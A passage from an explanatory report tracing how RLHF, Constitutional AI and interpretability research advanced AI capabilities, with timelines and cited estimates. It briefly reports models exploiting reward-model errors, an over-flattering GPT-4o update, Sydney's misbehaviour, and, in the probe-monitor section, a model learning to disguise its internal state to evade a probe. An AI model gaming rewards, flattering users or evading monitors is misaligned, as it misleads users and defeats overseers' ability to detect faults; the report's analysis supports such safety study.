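Rearranging this equation gives the reward in terms of the language model itself: r equals β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] plus a term that is the same for every answer to x. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, so the researchers could put the language model's own probabilities into the reward model's loss and train on the comparisons directly. In their tests, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, this worked about as well as reinforcement learning or better. Ziegler and colleagues had published the same formula 44 months earlier, in 2019, but used it only to estimate how close their models came to the best possible result.

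Developers still used preference training in 2025, usually as one of several stages. DeepSeek added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness late in R1's training, and kept that part short because longer training led the model to exploit the reward models' mistakes. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering, and partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Developers increasingly use models in place of human judges. Leading developers publish too little about their 2026 models for outsiders to know how much human judgement still goes into them, but people's preferences remain useful for qualities such as tone, which no automatic check can settle.

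### Counting from June 2017

The table counts from 12 June 2017, when Christiano and colleagues' paper appeared, and rounds to the nearest month.

| Event | Date | Months since June 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues apply the method to language models | 18 September 2019 | 27 |
| Stiennon and colleagues beat a much larger model at summaries | 2 September 2020 | 39 |
| OpenAI makes InstructGPT models the default for customers | 27 January 2022 | 55 |
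| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 66 |

The best figure for the lag to demonstration in language models is 39 months. The 2019 results on style came earlier, but the summaries in the same paper were too flawed to show that the method would make language models more useful in general. There was no lag for games and robots, because the 2017 paper itself reported a better result than conventional training on one game.

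The lag to adoption is 55 months if RLHF includes any training on human preferences. If it requires reinforcement learning against a reward model, 66 months is the safer figure. According to OpenAI's later index of its models, text-davinci-002, a 2022 successor to the first InstructGPT models, was trained to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. That method does not include reinforcement learning against a reward model, which the index lists for text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT.

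Stiennon and colleagues' September 2020 paper gave readers good evidence of what was coming. InstructGPT later repeated the paper's main result on a wider range of tasks and with a larger difference in size between the models. Readers in 2020 would still have had to guess how much the public would care about a chatbot.

### How much did RLHF research speed things up?

Two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended his work on RLHF in the forum post mentioned above. He made three arguments that it had not accelerated AI very much:

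- Other people would have developed RLHF anyway once it became commercially important.
- Imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, works nearly as well.
- Safety researchers are a small share of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to progress should be small.

He also argued that holding RLHF back would have created an overhang and led to faster progress later. In a footnote, he guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that time and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

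The first argument has some support. Ziegler and colleagues cite a separate group, Böhm and colleagues, who that same year trained a summariser on a reward learned from human ratings. The second argument is harder to reconcile with Stiennon and colleagues' results, since their preference-trained model beat a much larger model trained by imitation. But the larger model had learned from summaries by ordinary Reddit users, and one trained on carefully chosen examples might have done better.

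In a separate exchange, Christiano gave a rough number for the third argument. If 10% of researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about capability externalities, he would expect them to speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He reasoned that an extra 10% of people working directly on capabilities would add only about 3%, because research efforts overlap and progress also depends on computing power. Safety researchers would add less because they aren't trying to speed up progress. His opponent replied that safety researchers produce some of the field's most valuable ideas, citing human feedback as a prime example. Christiano answered that where safety-minded people had accelerated AI, they had mostly done it deliberately, above all by training GPT-3. His estimate is a reasonable starting point for safety research as a whole, but it doesn't show whether RLHF was an exception,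 and he said that particular cases need their own evidence.

The main critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. He also pointed out that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

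Christiano thought that ChatGPT had succeeded for other reasons: it was a conversational assistant, anyone could try it easily, and the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He expected that a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that people would have noticed the progress by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also objected that if every important event in AI got this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the total change in investment.

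Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing about the money after Habryka explained that he was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. An extra $10 billion is 2% to 5% of that, and Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of that size. They still disagreed about the effect on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought that the extra money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and that ChatGPT might have made the race between companies much worse.

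Both of these estimates are for the ChatGPT release, not for RLHF. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so his figures imply at least 4 to 8 weeks for RLHF itself. Christiano's estimate of a few days covered his own work over three years. Comparing the "few days" with the "16 weeks" would overstate their disagreement.

The best available test of RLHF's contribution was a comparison of text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Another commenter, who had tried text-davinci-002 in small Turing tests (conversations in which people try to tell a machine from a person), found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day of its release. Neither observation isolates RLHF, because OpenAI may have changed the training data or other methods between the two versions, and the older one had already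 learned from human ratings. The comparison therefore gives some evidence about the value of the reinforcement learning step, but much less about the value of human feedback as a whole.

A second apparent test came in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, began to behave badly in public. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that the next best method produced a chatbot nobody could sell. Others replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it poorly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models trained without RLHF did not. Sydney could also search the web, which gave users another way to manipulate it. One commenter suggested that RLHF might improve a model's good answers only modestly but do more to reduce how often it gives terrible ones. If so, ordinary benchmarks would understate RLHF's commercial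 value, and both sides could be partly right.

Neither Christiano nor Habryka was neutral, since Christiano was assessing his own work and Habryka had been arguing for two years that RLHF removed obstacles to selling AI. But both knew the history well, and by early 2023 it covered more than five years. They agreed on the main events and gave similar estimates of the money involved, but their estimates of the time involved differed by a factor of between 2 and 16. They still disagreed mostly about what OpenAI, Google and others would have done otherwise, which cannot be determined by comparing existing models. A historian can date RLHF's effects to within a few months and report the measured gains, but can give the acceleration only as a wide range of attributed estimates.

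## How did training on AI feedback become a source of data for stronger models?

RLHF depends on people comparing tens of thousands of model outputs, which is slow and expensive. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), published by the AI company Anthropic in December 2022, described a safety method that gives much of this work to a language model. The method made a chatbot less harmful without people labelling harmful answers. The procedure is not specific to harm, and developers have since used model-written judgements to train models for research reports, instruction following and general helpfulness. Some of these uses clearly come from the safety paper, but others probably would have appeared without it.

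### The two phases of Constitutional AI

The method starts with a chatbot trained on human feedback (RLHF) only to be helpful, so it will assist with almost anything, including crimes. The "constitution" is a set of short principles in ordinary English, 16 for each phase.

In the first phase, the model criticised and rewrote its own answers. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers ask the model to identify what is harmful about its answer, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. They then ask for a rewrite without the harmful content, and the model advises against hacking and explains why. The researchers repeated this four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. They then trained a pretrained model on the rewrites, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful.

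This phase used 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a language model wrote the rest.

The second phase replaces the human judge in RLHF with a separate feedback model. The model from the first phase writes two answers to each prompt. The feedback model then receives the conversation, one principle and both answers, marked A and B. The probabilities it assigns to the two letters become the label for that pair. These labels are used to train a reward model, and reinforcement learning follows as in ordinary RLHF.

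Bai and colleagues also had the feedback model reason in writing before it chose between two answers, using Kojima and colleagues' "Let's think step by step" prompt. This pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100% for every pair, so they limited them to between 40% and 60%. Without the limit, the trained chatbot gave more extreme answers.

People still wrote the principles, and the reward model was trained on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness as well as 182,831 AI-generated comparisons for harmlessness.

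### What the paper measured

Crowdworkers talked to pairs of models and chose the better reply. The researchers collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, and converted them into ratings like those in chess. The model trained in both phases was less harmful than models trained on human feedback at the same level of helpfulness. It was also almost never evasive, whereas the earlier models often gave stock refusals. The first phase alone produced a model that was less helpful than either of the models trained on human feedback, and more harmful than the one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

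Anthropic (2023) later described the new model as "both more helpful and more harmless than standard RLHF". But the comparison favoured the new method, because the researchers told testers to prefer replies that explained their objections over evasive ones. The older model had learned from labels collected without that instruction, when workers often rewarded evasiveness. Some of its disadvantage therefore came from outdated instructions, and new human labels might have removed that part.

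The criticism step may matter less than it seems. Bai and colleagues found that the model's criticisms were often inaccurate, and that large models did about as well when asked to rewrite an answer without criticizing it first. *Reward Engine* (2026) cites later work that also found that asking a model to try again can account for gains researchers had credited to criticism.

These measurements concern harmlessness and helpfulness, not mathematics or programming. Bai and colleagues wrote that the same methods could also change a model's style or personality, and that developers could generate labels for "dozens of behavioral axes". They also warned that making a model's behaviour easier to control would make it easier to train harmful systems.

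### Changing one principle

Suppose a developer replaces the principle "choose the less harmful answer" with "choose the answer whose proof is complete". The prompt is to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even. Answer A writes the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 and adds them to get 2(a + b + 1), which is even. Answer B notes that 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16, and concludes that the pattern always holds.

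Both answers are harmless, so under the original principle the feedback model might give each a probability of 50%. Under the new one, it might give 90% to A. (These numbers are invented.) If p is the probability given to A, and d is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the loss for this pair is

loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

This is the ordinary RLHF loss, adapted to a judge that can be partly sure. It is smallest when d = log[p / (1 − p)]. When p is 50%, the best difference is 0, so the reward model learns to score the two answers equally. When p is 90%, the best difference is about 2.2, so it learns to score the complete proof well above the list of examples. Reinforcement learning then makes complete proofs more likely.

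The developer has changed one sentence in the feedback model's prompt. Generating the answers, reading the probabilities, training the reward model and running the reinforcement learning all stay the same. The developer would also want to replace the hostile requests with theorems and supply suitable sample judgements, but these are inputs to the same procedure. The developer can adapt the first phase just as easily, by asking the model which steps its proof leaves out.

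Researchers now make this kind of substitution routinely. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes using an AI judge to train agents that write research reports. The judge scores each report from 0 to 4 on one criterion at a time. Some criteria concern facts, and others concern reasoning, such as whether the report draws a required comparison.

The substitution works only if the judge can recognise a complete proof. A judge that misses gaps will consistently reward proofs that only look complete. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but with little bias, and AI feedback as consistent but potentially heavily biased. Different people's mistakes partly cancel out, while a single model can repeat a mistake on thousands of pairs. The paper also cites a finding that basic AI feedback made models more harmless but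 sometimes less correct.

### From harmlessness to general quality

Bai and colleagues had not compared AI labels with human labels for the same task. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made that comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, first posted in September 2023 (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained one set of small models on human preferences and another on the preferences of a larger model, then asked people to judge the results. The baseline was a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

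| Measure | Baseline | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: how often people preferred the model to the baseline | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: how often people preferred the model to the baseline | – | 64% | 63% |
| Share of replies that people judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. This saving counts as a capability effect even if the resulting model is no better.

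They also tested whether the judge had to be larger than the model being trained. With a judge of the same size, people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time. In another experiment, the judge scored each answer directly, without a separate reward model. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting model were the same model, and people preferred the trained version 66% of the time, so the model had improved using its own judgements. These figures come from the paper's 2024 conference version, so some of the results may date from after September 2023.

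In January 2024, Yuan, Pang and colleagues took this further in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* by repeating the cycle. They started with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade answers. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them out of five. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one and trained the model on these pairs using Direct Preference Optimization. The improved model then produced and graded the data for the next round.

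On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the model won 9.94% of the time after its initial training, 15.38% after one round of training on its own data, and 20.44% after a second. The last score was higher than that of a 2023 version of GPT-4, but this does not mean the model was more capable overall, because *Reward Engine* notes that model judges are sensitive to how an answer is presented.

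The training did not improve the model's answers on mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that it mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had, which means most of the gain was elicitation. A year later, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) still described existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics. So although the example with the proofs is easy to set up, it would probably have given disappointing results in 2024.

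DeepSeek combined feedback from fixed rules with AI feedback in V3, the predecessor of its reasoning model R1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024), the company used fixed rules wherever it could, such as comparing a final answer with the known one or running a program against tests. For creative writing and other open-ended requests, where fixed rules are little help, it used what it called "the constitutional AI approach", citing Bai and colleagues, with V3's own votes as the feedback.

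V3 was already good at judging answers. It scored 87.0% on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers, and 89.6% when it took the majority of six votes. More votes do not always help much. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), going from 1 vote to 32 raised a 27-billion-parameter reward model's score only from 69.9 to 71.0.

DeepSeek credited the constitutional approach with a significant improvement in "subjective evaluations", but did not publish a comparison of results with and without it. V3 scored much higher than its predecessor on tests of open-ended conversation, such as Arena-Hard, where the score rose from 76.2 to 85.5. But V3 also had a new and much larger underlying model, so it is unclear how much the approach contributed.

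By July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot was using a similar arrangement for its Kimi K2 model. Moonshot says K2 acted as its own critic on tasks without a checkable answer. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) explains that Moonshot first taught K2 to judge using collections of preference data. One copy of the model then wrote answers, and another compared them in pairs against written criteria such as clarity and relevance. Moonshot also kept updating the critic with results from tasks that do have checkable answers. This is a sensible response to the weak-judge problem, although skill at checking arithmetic may not carry over to judging an essay.

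### Rubrics in 2026

Much of the 2026 research on AI feedback uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats Constitutional AI as a very general case of this approach, because it applies the same few principles to every question. Newer rubrics are often written for a single question.

*ActReview* (2026) trains a model to give feedback on scientific papers. A general rubric might reward any reviewer who recommends "additional experiments", even one who misses the particular comparison the paper needs. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4 write separate criteria for each case after seeing sample reviews, including weak ones. They fixed the criteria before reinforcement learning began.

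*Autorubric* (2026) reports gains beyond the training task. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model to follow complex instructions, using 402 prompts with an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria each. A Gemini model graded the responses. On a separate test of instruction following, the trained model did as well or better on eight of nine types of instruction, with gains of at most 4.5 percentage points.

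Human judgement is still part of many of these systems. Experts wrote *Autorubric*'s criteria, and *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics that rank reports as people do. Removing people completely carries a risk, because a model rewarded for meeting its own criteria may write trivial ones, as *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns. These are research papers, often on small models, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of how leading developers train their largest systems.

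### Direct descent and parallel invention

The table measures delays to the nearest month from 15 December 2022, the date on the announcement page for Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*. The first event is Anthropic's own use of the method. In May 2023, the company published the principles it was using to train its Claude models.

| Event | Date | Months since December 2022 | Link to Constitutional AI |
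|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes Claude's principles | May 2023 | 5 | Same developer |
| Lee and colleagues compare AI and human feedback | September 2023 | 9 | Direct: they credit Bai and colleagues |
| Yuan and colleagues train a model on its own grades | January 2024 | 13 | Mixed |
| DeepSeek describes V3's training | December 2024 | 24 | Direct: the report cites the method |
| Moonshot releases K2 | July 2025 | 31 | Similar method, descent unclear |

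The best figure for the lag to demonstration is nine months, because Lee and colleagues were the first in this history to show that AI feedback could match human feedback on ordinary helpfulness. The lag to adoption is five months, because the definition used here counts Anthropic's own use. However, Claude's principles were mainly about behaviour. The lag is 24 months if adoption means a rival developer using the method to improve a model's general quality, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-V3.

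The case that later training methods came directly from Bai and colleagues' work is strongest for the second phase, in which a model's choices train the reward model. Lee and colleagues describe that work as the first to explore this approach, and DeepSeek cites it for the feedback the company used on open-ended questions.

The first phase of Constitutional AI was less original than the second. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that several methods from 2021 and 2022 were "very similar" to it. Other researchers were also having models produce their own training data. About nine months earlier, STaR had trained a model on its own correct reasoning. Self-Instruct, in which a model invents new instructions and answers them, appeared in the same month as Constitutional AI. Yuan and colleagues later used Self-Instruct to generate their prompts, so their work on AI feedback also drew on the research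 into self-generated data.

Constitutional AI deserves little credit for synthetic training data in general, and less for recent progress in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek attributes much of V3's strength in mathematics to training data generated with R1. Adding such data to an older model's training raised its score on a set of competition problems from 74.6% to 83.2%. The rewards used to train R1 to reason came largely from checking final answers, which does not require a constitution.

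Constitutional AI can more plausibly be credited with the use of AI feedback on open-ended tasks, but it probably still sped up that use only slightly. RLHF already relied on judgments of model outputs, language models were becoming good enough to make those judgments, and a tenfold saving on labels gave every developer a reason to try. Without the paper, another group would probably have published something close to its second phase within a year.

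## Has interpretability research made models more capable, and how soon?

RLHF and Constitutional AI are training methods, so people could expect them to affect capabilities. Interpretability research tries to explain how trained models produce their outputs, and usually leaves the models unchanged. But at least one interpretability finding has influenced how people build new models. In March 2022, researchers at Anthropic published a study of "induction heads", parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. By the end of that year, another group had used the finding to design a kind of language model that needs less compute. NVIDIA now releases models of up to 550 billion parameters whose design is partly based on that work, though it is hard to say how much of their performance comes from the original finding.

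### How induction heads work

Most language models are Transformers, which rely on components called attention heads. As the model processes a word, each head searches the earlier words for relevant ones and brings in information from them. (Models actually process tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

Suppose a text has already mentioned "Harry Potter" and the model reaches the word "Harry" again. An induction head attends to the word that came after "Harry" last time and makes "Potter" more likely to come next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which gives each word a record of the word before it. The induction head finds "Potter" by searching for the word with a record of "Harry". This works for any pair of words, even a random one.

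*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identified these heads by showing models random sequences of tokens that repeated. A head qualified if it attended to the token that had followed the current one earlier in the sequence, and made the model more likely to predict that token next. The researchers wanted to know whether induction heads explain in-context learning, which they defined as a model's ability to predict a text better as it reads more of it. They measured this ability by comparing a model's error on the 500th token with its error on the 50th.

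"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training. During a short period early in training, induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply. Changing a model's design so that the heads formed at a different time also changed when the improvement occurred. In small models, switching the heads off greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mainly correlational, and the paper called its evidence "preliminary and indirect".

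Later work supports the causal claim in somewhat more realistic models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off every induction head in models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Their predictions of artificial token sequences fell to chance, while switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. A 3-billion-parameter model lost most of the ability but still did better than chance, so larger models may have other ways to do the task.

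Olsson and colleagues gave safety as their reason for this research. They hoped reverse-engineering models would help people fix current safety problems and anticipate later ones. Any effect their finding had on capabilities was therefore a side effect, or "capability externality."

### A test for cheaper models

Attention compares each word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models instead update a fixed-size memory with each word, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. In 2022 these models did well on audio and time series but were clearly worse than Transformers at language.

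In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small tests based on Olsson and colleagues' work to look for what state space models lacked. In the induction test, a special marker appears in a string of letters and again at the end, and the model must produce the letter that followed it the first time. In the associative recall test, the model must remember several pairs and, when shown one member of a pair, give the other.

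Existing state space models did badly on the induction test. Fu and colleagues concluded that the models could not remember what came after a particular word or compare words in different parts of a text. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. When the layer reads "Potter" in "Harry Potter", a short-term memory still holds "Harry". A multiplication lets "Potter" into a longer-term memory only if the previous word was "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, a second multiplication releases "Potter".

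The researchers then trained language models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better.

| Type of model | Score on the induction test | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
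| Transformer | 100% | 20.6 | – |

H3 passed the test and came close to the Transformer on real text, which suggests that the test measures something important for language. The test is an imperfect guide to performance on text, since S4D beat Gated State Spaces on the test but did slightly worse on text.

The last column makes it harder to credit the induction test with H3's success. Gated State Spaces scored barely above the 5% expected from guessing on that test, yet with two attention layers it beat the Transformer and nearly matched the H3 hybrid. Attention layers can do induction themselves, so once a model has a few, it probably matters much less whether its other layers can do it too.

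Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids of H3 and attention with up to 2.7 billion parameters. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer of similar size. This speed came from the state space design, which existed before the work on induction heads. Training at this scale also required a new algorithm to run that design efficiently on graphics chips.

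In February 2023, a group that included several of the same researchers published Hyena, a successor without attention layers (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023, *Hyena Hierarchy*). They designed it with tests "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations. They made the tests harder with longer sequences and more symbols. On associative recall with sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2%. None of the other attention-free models scored above 2.3%, and the Transformers ran out of memory.

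On ordinary text, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters reached a perplexity of 9.2, compared with 9.1 for a Transformer of the same size. Poli and colleagues report that Hyena needed 20% less training computation, although their figures for this pair give about 18%. Hyena became faster than a well-optimised version of attention only when texts reached a length between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and all the Hyena language models they tested had fewer than a billion parameters.

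They also found that models ranked in the same order on their small tests as on a large collection of real text. If this holds more widely, it explains how the finding about induction heads could help model designers. The test models have only two layers and are cheap to train, so designers can reject a bad idea before paying to train a full language model.

### Mamba's mixed ancestry

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, December 2023) brought state space models much closer to general use. It built on intuitions from induction heads and from another test, selective copying, in which a model must remember some tokens and ignore others scattered among them.

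Earlier state space models updated their memory by the same rule for every word. Mamba lets the rule depend on the word. In its simplest form, the update is

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t−1} + g_t x_t, where g_t = σ(w x_t + b).

Here x_t is the current input, h_t is the memory after reading it, and w and b are numbers learned in training. The function σ keeps g_t, called the gate, between 0 and 1. If the gate were always 0.1, each word's contribution to the memory would shrink to about 0.5% of its original size after 50 more words. Mamba can instead learn to keep the gate near 0 for irrelevant words, so that they barely change the memory, and to raise it for words worth remembering.

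Gu and Dao trained a small Mamba model on an induction test with 256-token sequences. It still answered perfectly on sequences of more than a million tokens, while no other method they tried worked beyond twice the training length. Adding Mamba's selection mechanism to an earlier state space model raised its accuracy on selective copying from 18.3% to 97.0%.

The gains carried over to language. A 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model averaged 63.3% on standard tests. Pythia, a series of Transformers trained on the same data, scored 59.1% at the same size and 61.7% with 6.9 billion parameters. Mamba also generated text about five times as fast as Transformers of similar size.

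Research on induction heads contributed only partly to Mamba. It gave the designers a clear goal and a way to measure progress, but not the mechanism. Selective copying comes from an older line of research on memory in neural networks. The gate in the equation is a classic device from recurrent networks, an earlier family of language models, and Gu and Dao say this connection guided their choice. Other researchers had already tried letting parts of the update vary, but this made the models slow to train. The idea became practical only with Mamba's new way of doing the calculation on graphics chips.

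The results also depended on the details of the tests. Gu and Dao found that H3 and Hyena performed similarly on their version of the induction test, whereas Poli and colleagues had reported that Hyena was better. Tri Dao co-wrote all three papers, so their shared use of induction heads doesn't show that the idea had spread widely.

### From Mamba to NVIDIA's hybrids

By 2025, NVIDIA was combining Mamba layers with attention in the Nemotron models. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company used only a few attention layers because attention stores more information as a text gets longer, while Mamba-2 layers, a later version of Gu and Dao's design, store a fixed amount. NVIDIA kept some attention so that information could pass accurately between any two parts of the text. The company says the hybrids generate text faster than Transformers of similar size and can reach leading accuracy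 on reasoning tests.

The smallest model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) has 31.6 billion parameters and uses 3.2 billion of them for each token. In June 2026, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) described a version of the hybrid with 550 billion parameters that uses 55 billion for each token. In October 2026, NVIDIA kept the combination for the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

The reasons designers give change over time. Fu and colleagues chose their tests because of Olsson and colleagues' work, and Gu and Dao still named induction heads as one source of intuition. NVIDIA justifies its Mamba layers by their efficiency. *Mamba-3* (2026) attributes its improvements to the theory of state space models.

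| Event | Date | Months since 8 March 2022 | Role of interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues publish H3 | 28 December 2022 | 10 | Source of the tests used in the design |
| Poli and colleagues publish Hyena | February 2023 | 11 | Source of the tests used in the design |
| Gu and Dao publish Mamba | December 2023 | 21 | One of several sources |
| NVIDIA describes Nemotron 3 | December 2025 | 45 | Indirect, through Mamba |
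| NVIDIA describes Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 51 | Indirect, through Mamba |

The lag from publication of the induction heads study to demonstration is 10 months if better state space models count as a capability effect. It is 21 months if the new design has to match a strong Transformer without using attention, which Mamba was the first to do. (Anthropic researchers had already described induction heads in very small models in 2021, and starting from that paper would add a few months.)

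If NVIDIA counts as a leading developer, the lag to adoption is less than 45 months, because NVIDIA had used the combination earlier in 2025, in Nemotron-H and Nemotron 2 Nano.

Interpretability research probably brought the capability gains forward by much less time than any of these lags. Fu and colleagues trace associative recall to a paper from 2016, so a test that exposed the weakness of state space models already existed. The study of induction heads added a reason to believe that such a simple test could predict how well a model would handle language.

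### Other cases that researchers cite

Induction heads are the best-documented example, but defenders of the field offer more. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) says the discovery of induction heads also benefited BASED, another state space design. His other examples include Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 used a method for explaining an image classifier's decisions to find a better classifier, and "register tokens", extra inputs that improved image models.

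Potts also credits the study of "attention sinks" with fundamental improvements. These are tokens, often the first in a text, that receive a lot of attention even when they carry little useful information. He doesn't give dates or measured gains for this work, so the lag can't be calculated from his account. He also describes much of it as informal analysis, unlike the systematic study of a model's internals that people usually mean by interpretability. If informal analysis counts as interpretability, then so does almost any careful attempt to understand why a model fails.

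### Using a model's internal state as a reward

In February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire reported a more direct use of the field's tools. Its paper *Features as Rewards* describes training a model to make fewer false claims by using signals from inside the model as the reward. The figures below are the company's own.

The method relies on probes, small classifiers that make predictions from the numbers a model computes internally. Goodfire had Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, a model with 12 billion parameters, write long answers to factual questions. A Gemini model with web search then checked the claims in those answers. Goodfire used the results to train probes to predict whether a claim was correct from Gemma's internal state alone.

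One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another flags those that are probably false. The model then writes a correction or withdraws the claim, and two more probes grade what it wrote. These grades are the reward in reinforcement learning.

The main attraction is low cost. About 360 training steps cost roughly $2,500, whereas paying Gemini to check every correction would have spent that in three to five steps. As with AI feedback, making judgements cheaper is itself an effect on capabilities.

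On 999 test prompts, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations, meaning false claims that the model presents as fact. But the full system also used the probes while the model was answering, and chose the best of 32 candidate corrections each time. Goodfire divides the reduction as follows:

- about 35 percentage points came from putting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which stopped it from building on its own mistakes;
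- about 12.5 came from the corrections to individual claims;
- about 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.

The untrained model already had about 31% fewer hallucinations when it used the probes and inserted corrections as it went, so training changed the model itself much less than the headline figure suggests. Goodfire found no loss on standard benchmarks, but this does not show that general ability improved.

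The method and the demonstration appeared together, so there was no lag between them. Goodfire says earlier researchers had already shown that a model's internal state contains information about its hallucinations, and the lag would be longer if counted from that finding.

### Can a probe still work as a monitor?

Probes could help people detect a model that is lying or hiding something. Critics worry that using them in training will destroy this ability. If a model gets a higher reward when a probe detects nothing wrong, it may learn to change its internal state so that the probe no longer detects its misbehaviour, and keep misbehaving.

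Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* concedes that simple versions of the method have this problem. The company's solution is to run the probes on an unchanging copy of the original model as it processes text written by the model in training. The model in training can't improve its reward by disguising its own internal state, because the probes don't measure it, so it has to change the text it writes.

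Goodfire reports that the probes still worked after training, even when it applied them to the trained model's internal state. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one kind of error in a fairly small model. The copy also doesn't stop a model from learning to write false claims that the probes misjudge. And a probe for factual mistakes might keep working after training even if a probe for deliberate deception would not.

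Goodfire also suggests using different tools for training and for testing. Training needs tools that are fast and use little compute, while those for a final check before release can be slower and more thorough. Goodfire acknowledges that such solutions are still hypothetical and would need extensive testing before use on a leading model. It also notes that different tools often rest on the same assumptions about how models represent information, so they could fail in the same way.

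### Three ways to a capability effect

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan's forum post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* distinguishes three ways this research might advance capabilities.

The first is direct insight, where an attempt to make a model easier to understand also makes it more capable. They knew of no examples. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers whose opinions they collected, pointed out that methods for making networks more interpretable often make them perform worse.

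The second is motivation, where a finding gives someone else an idea for improving models. Hobbhahn and Chan had in mind two recent papers, evidently H3 and Hyena, whose authors had confirmed that induction heads were a core motivation.

Finally, better tools could speed up ordinary development. A developer who can see whether a model has learned a particular concept doesn't have to wait for a full round of training and testing. Goodfire's probes are the closest example, since they replace slow fact-checking with a signal that takes little compute. The lag is likely to be shorter for tools than for findings that motivate a new design. A working tool can improve the next model a developer trains, but a new design may take years to reach a product because someone has to develop it and scale it up.

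Sceptics reply that hardly any gain inspired by interpretability has survived in larger models. They often cite Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", the argument that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human insight. This view was reasonable in 2023, when the largest H3 and Mamba models had about 3 billion parameters and Hyena's language results stopped below 1 billion. It is harder to defend now that Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose design traces back partly to interpretability research, has reached 550 billion parameters.

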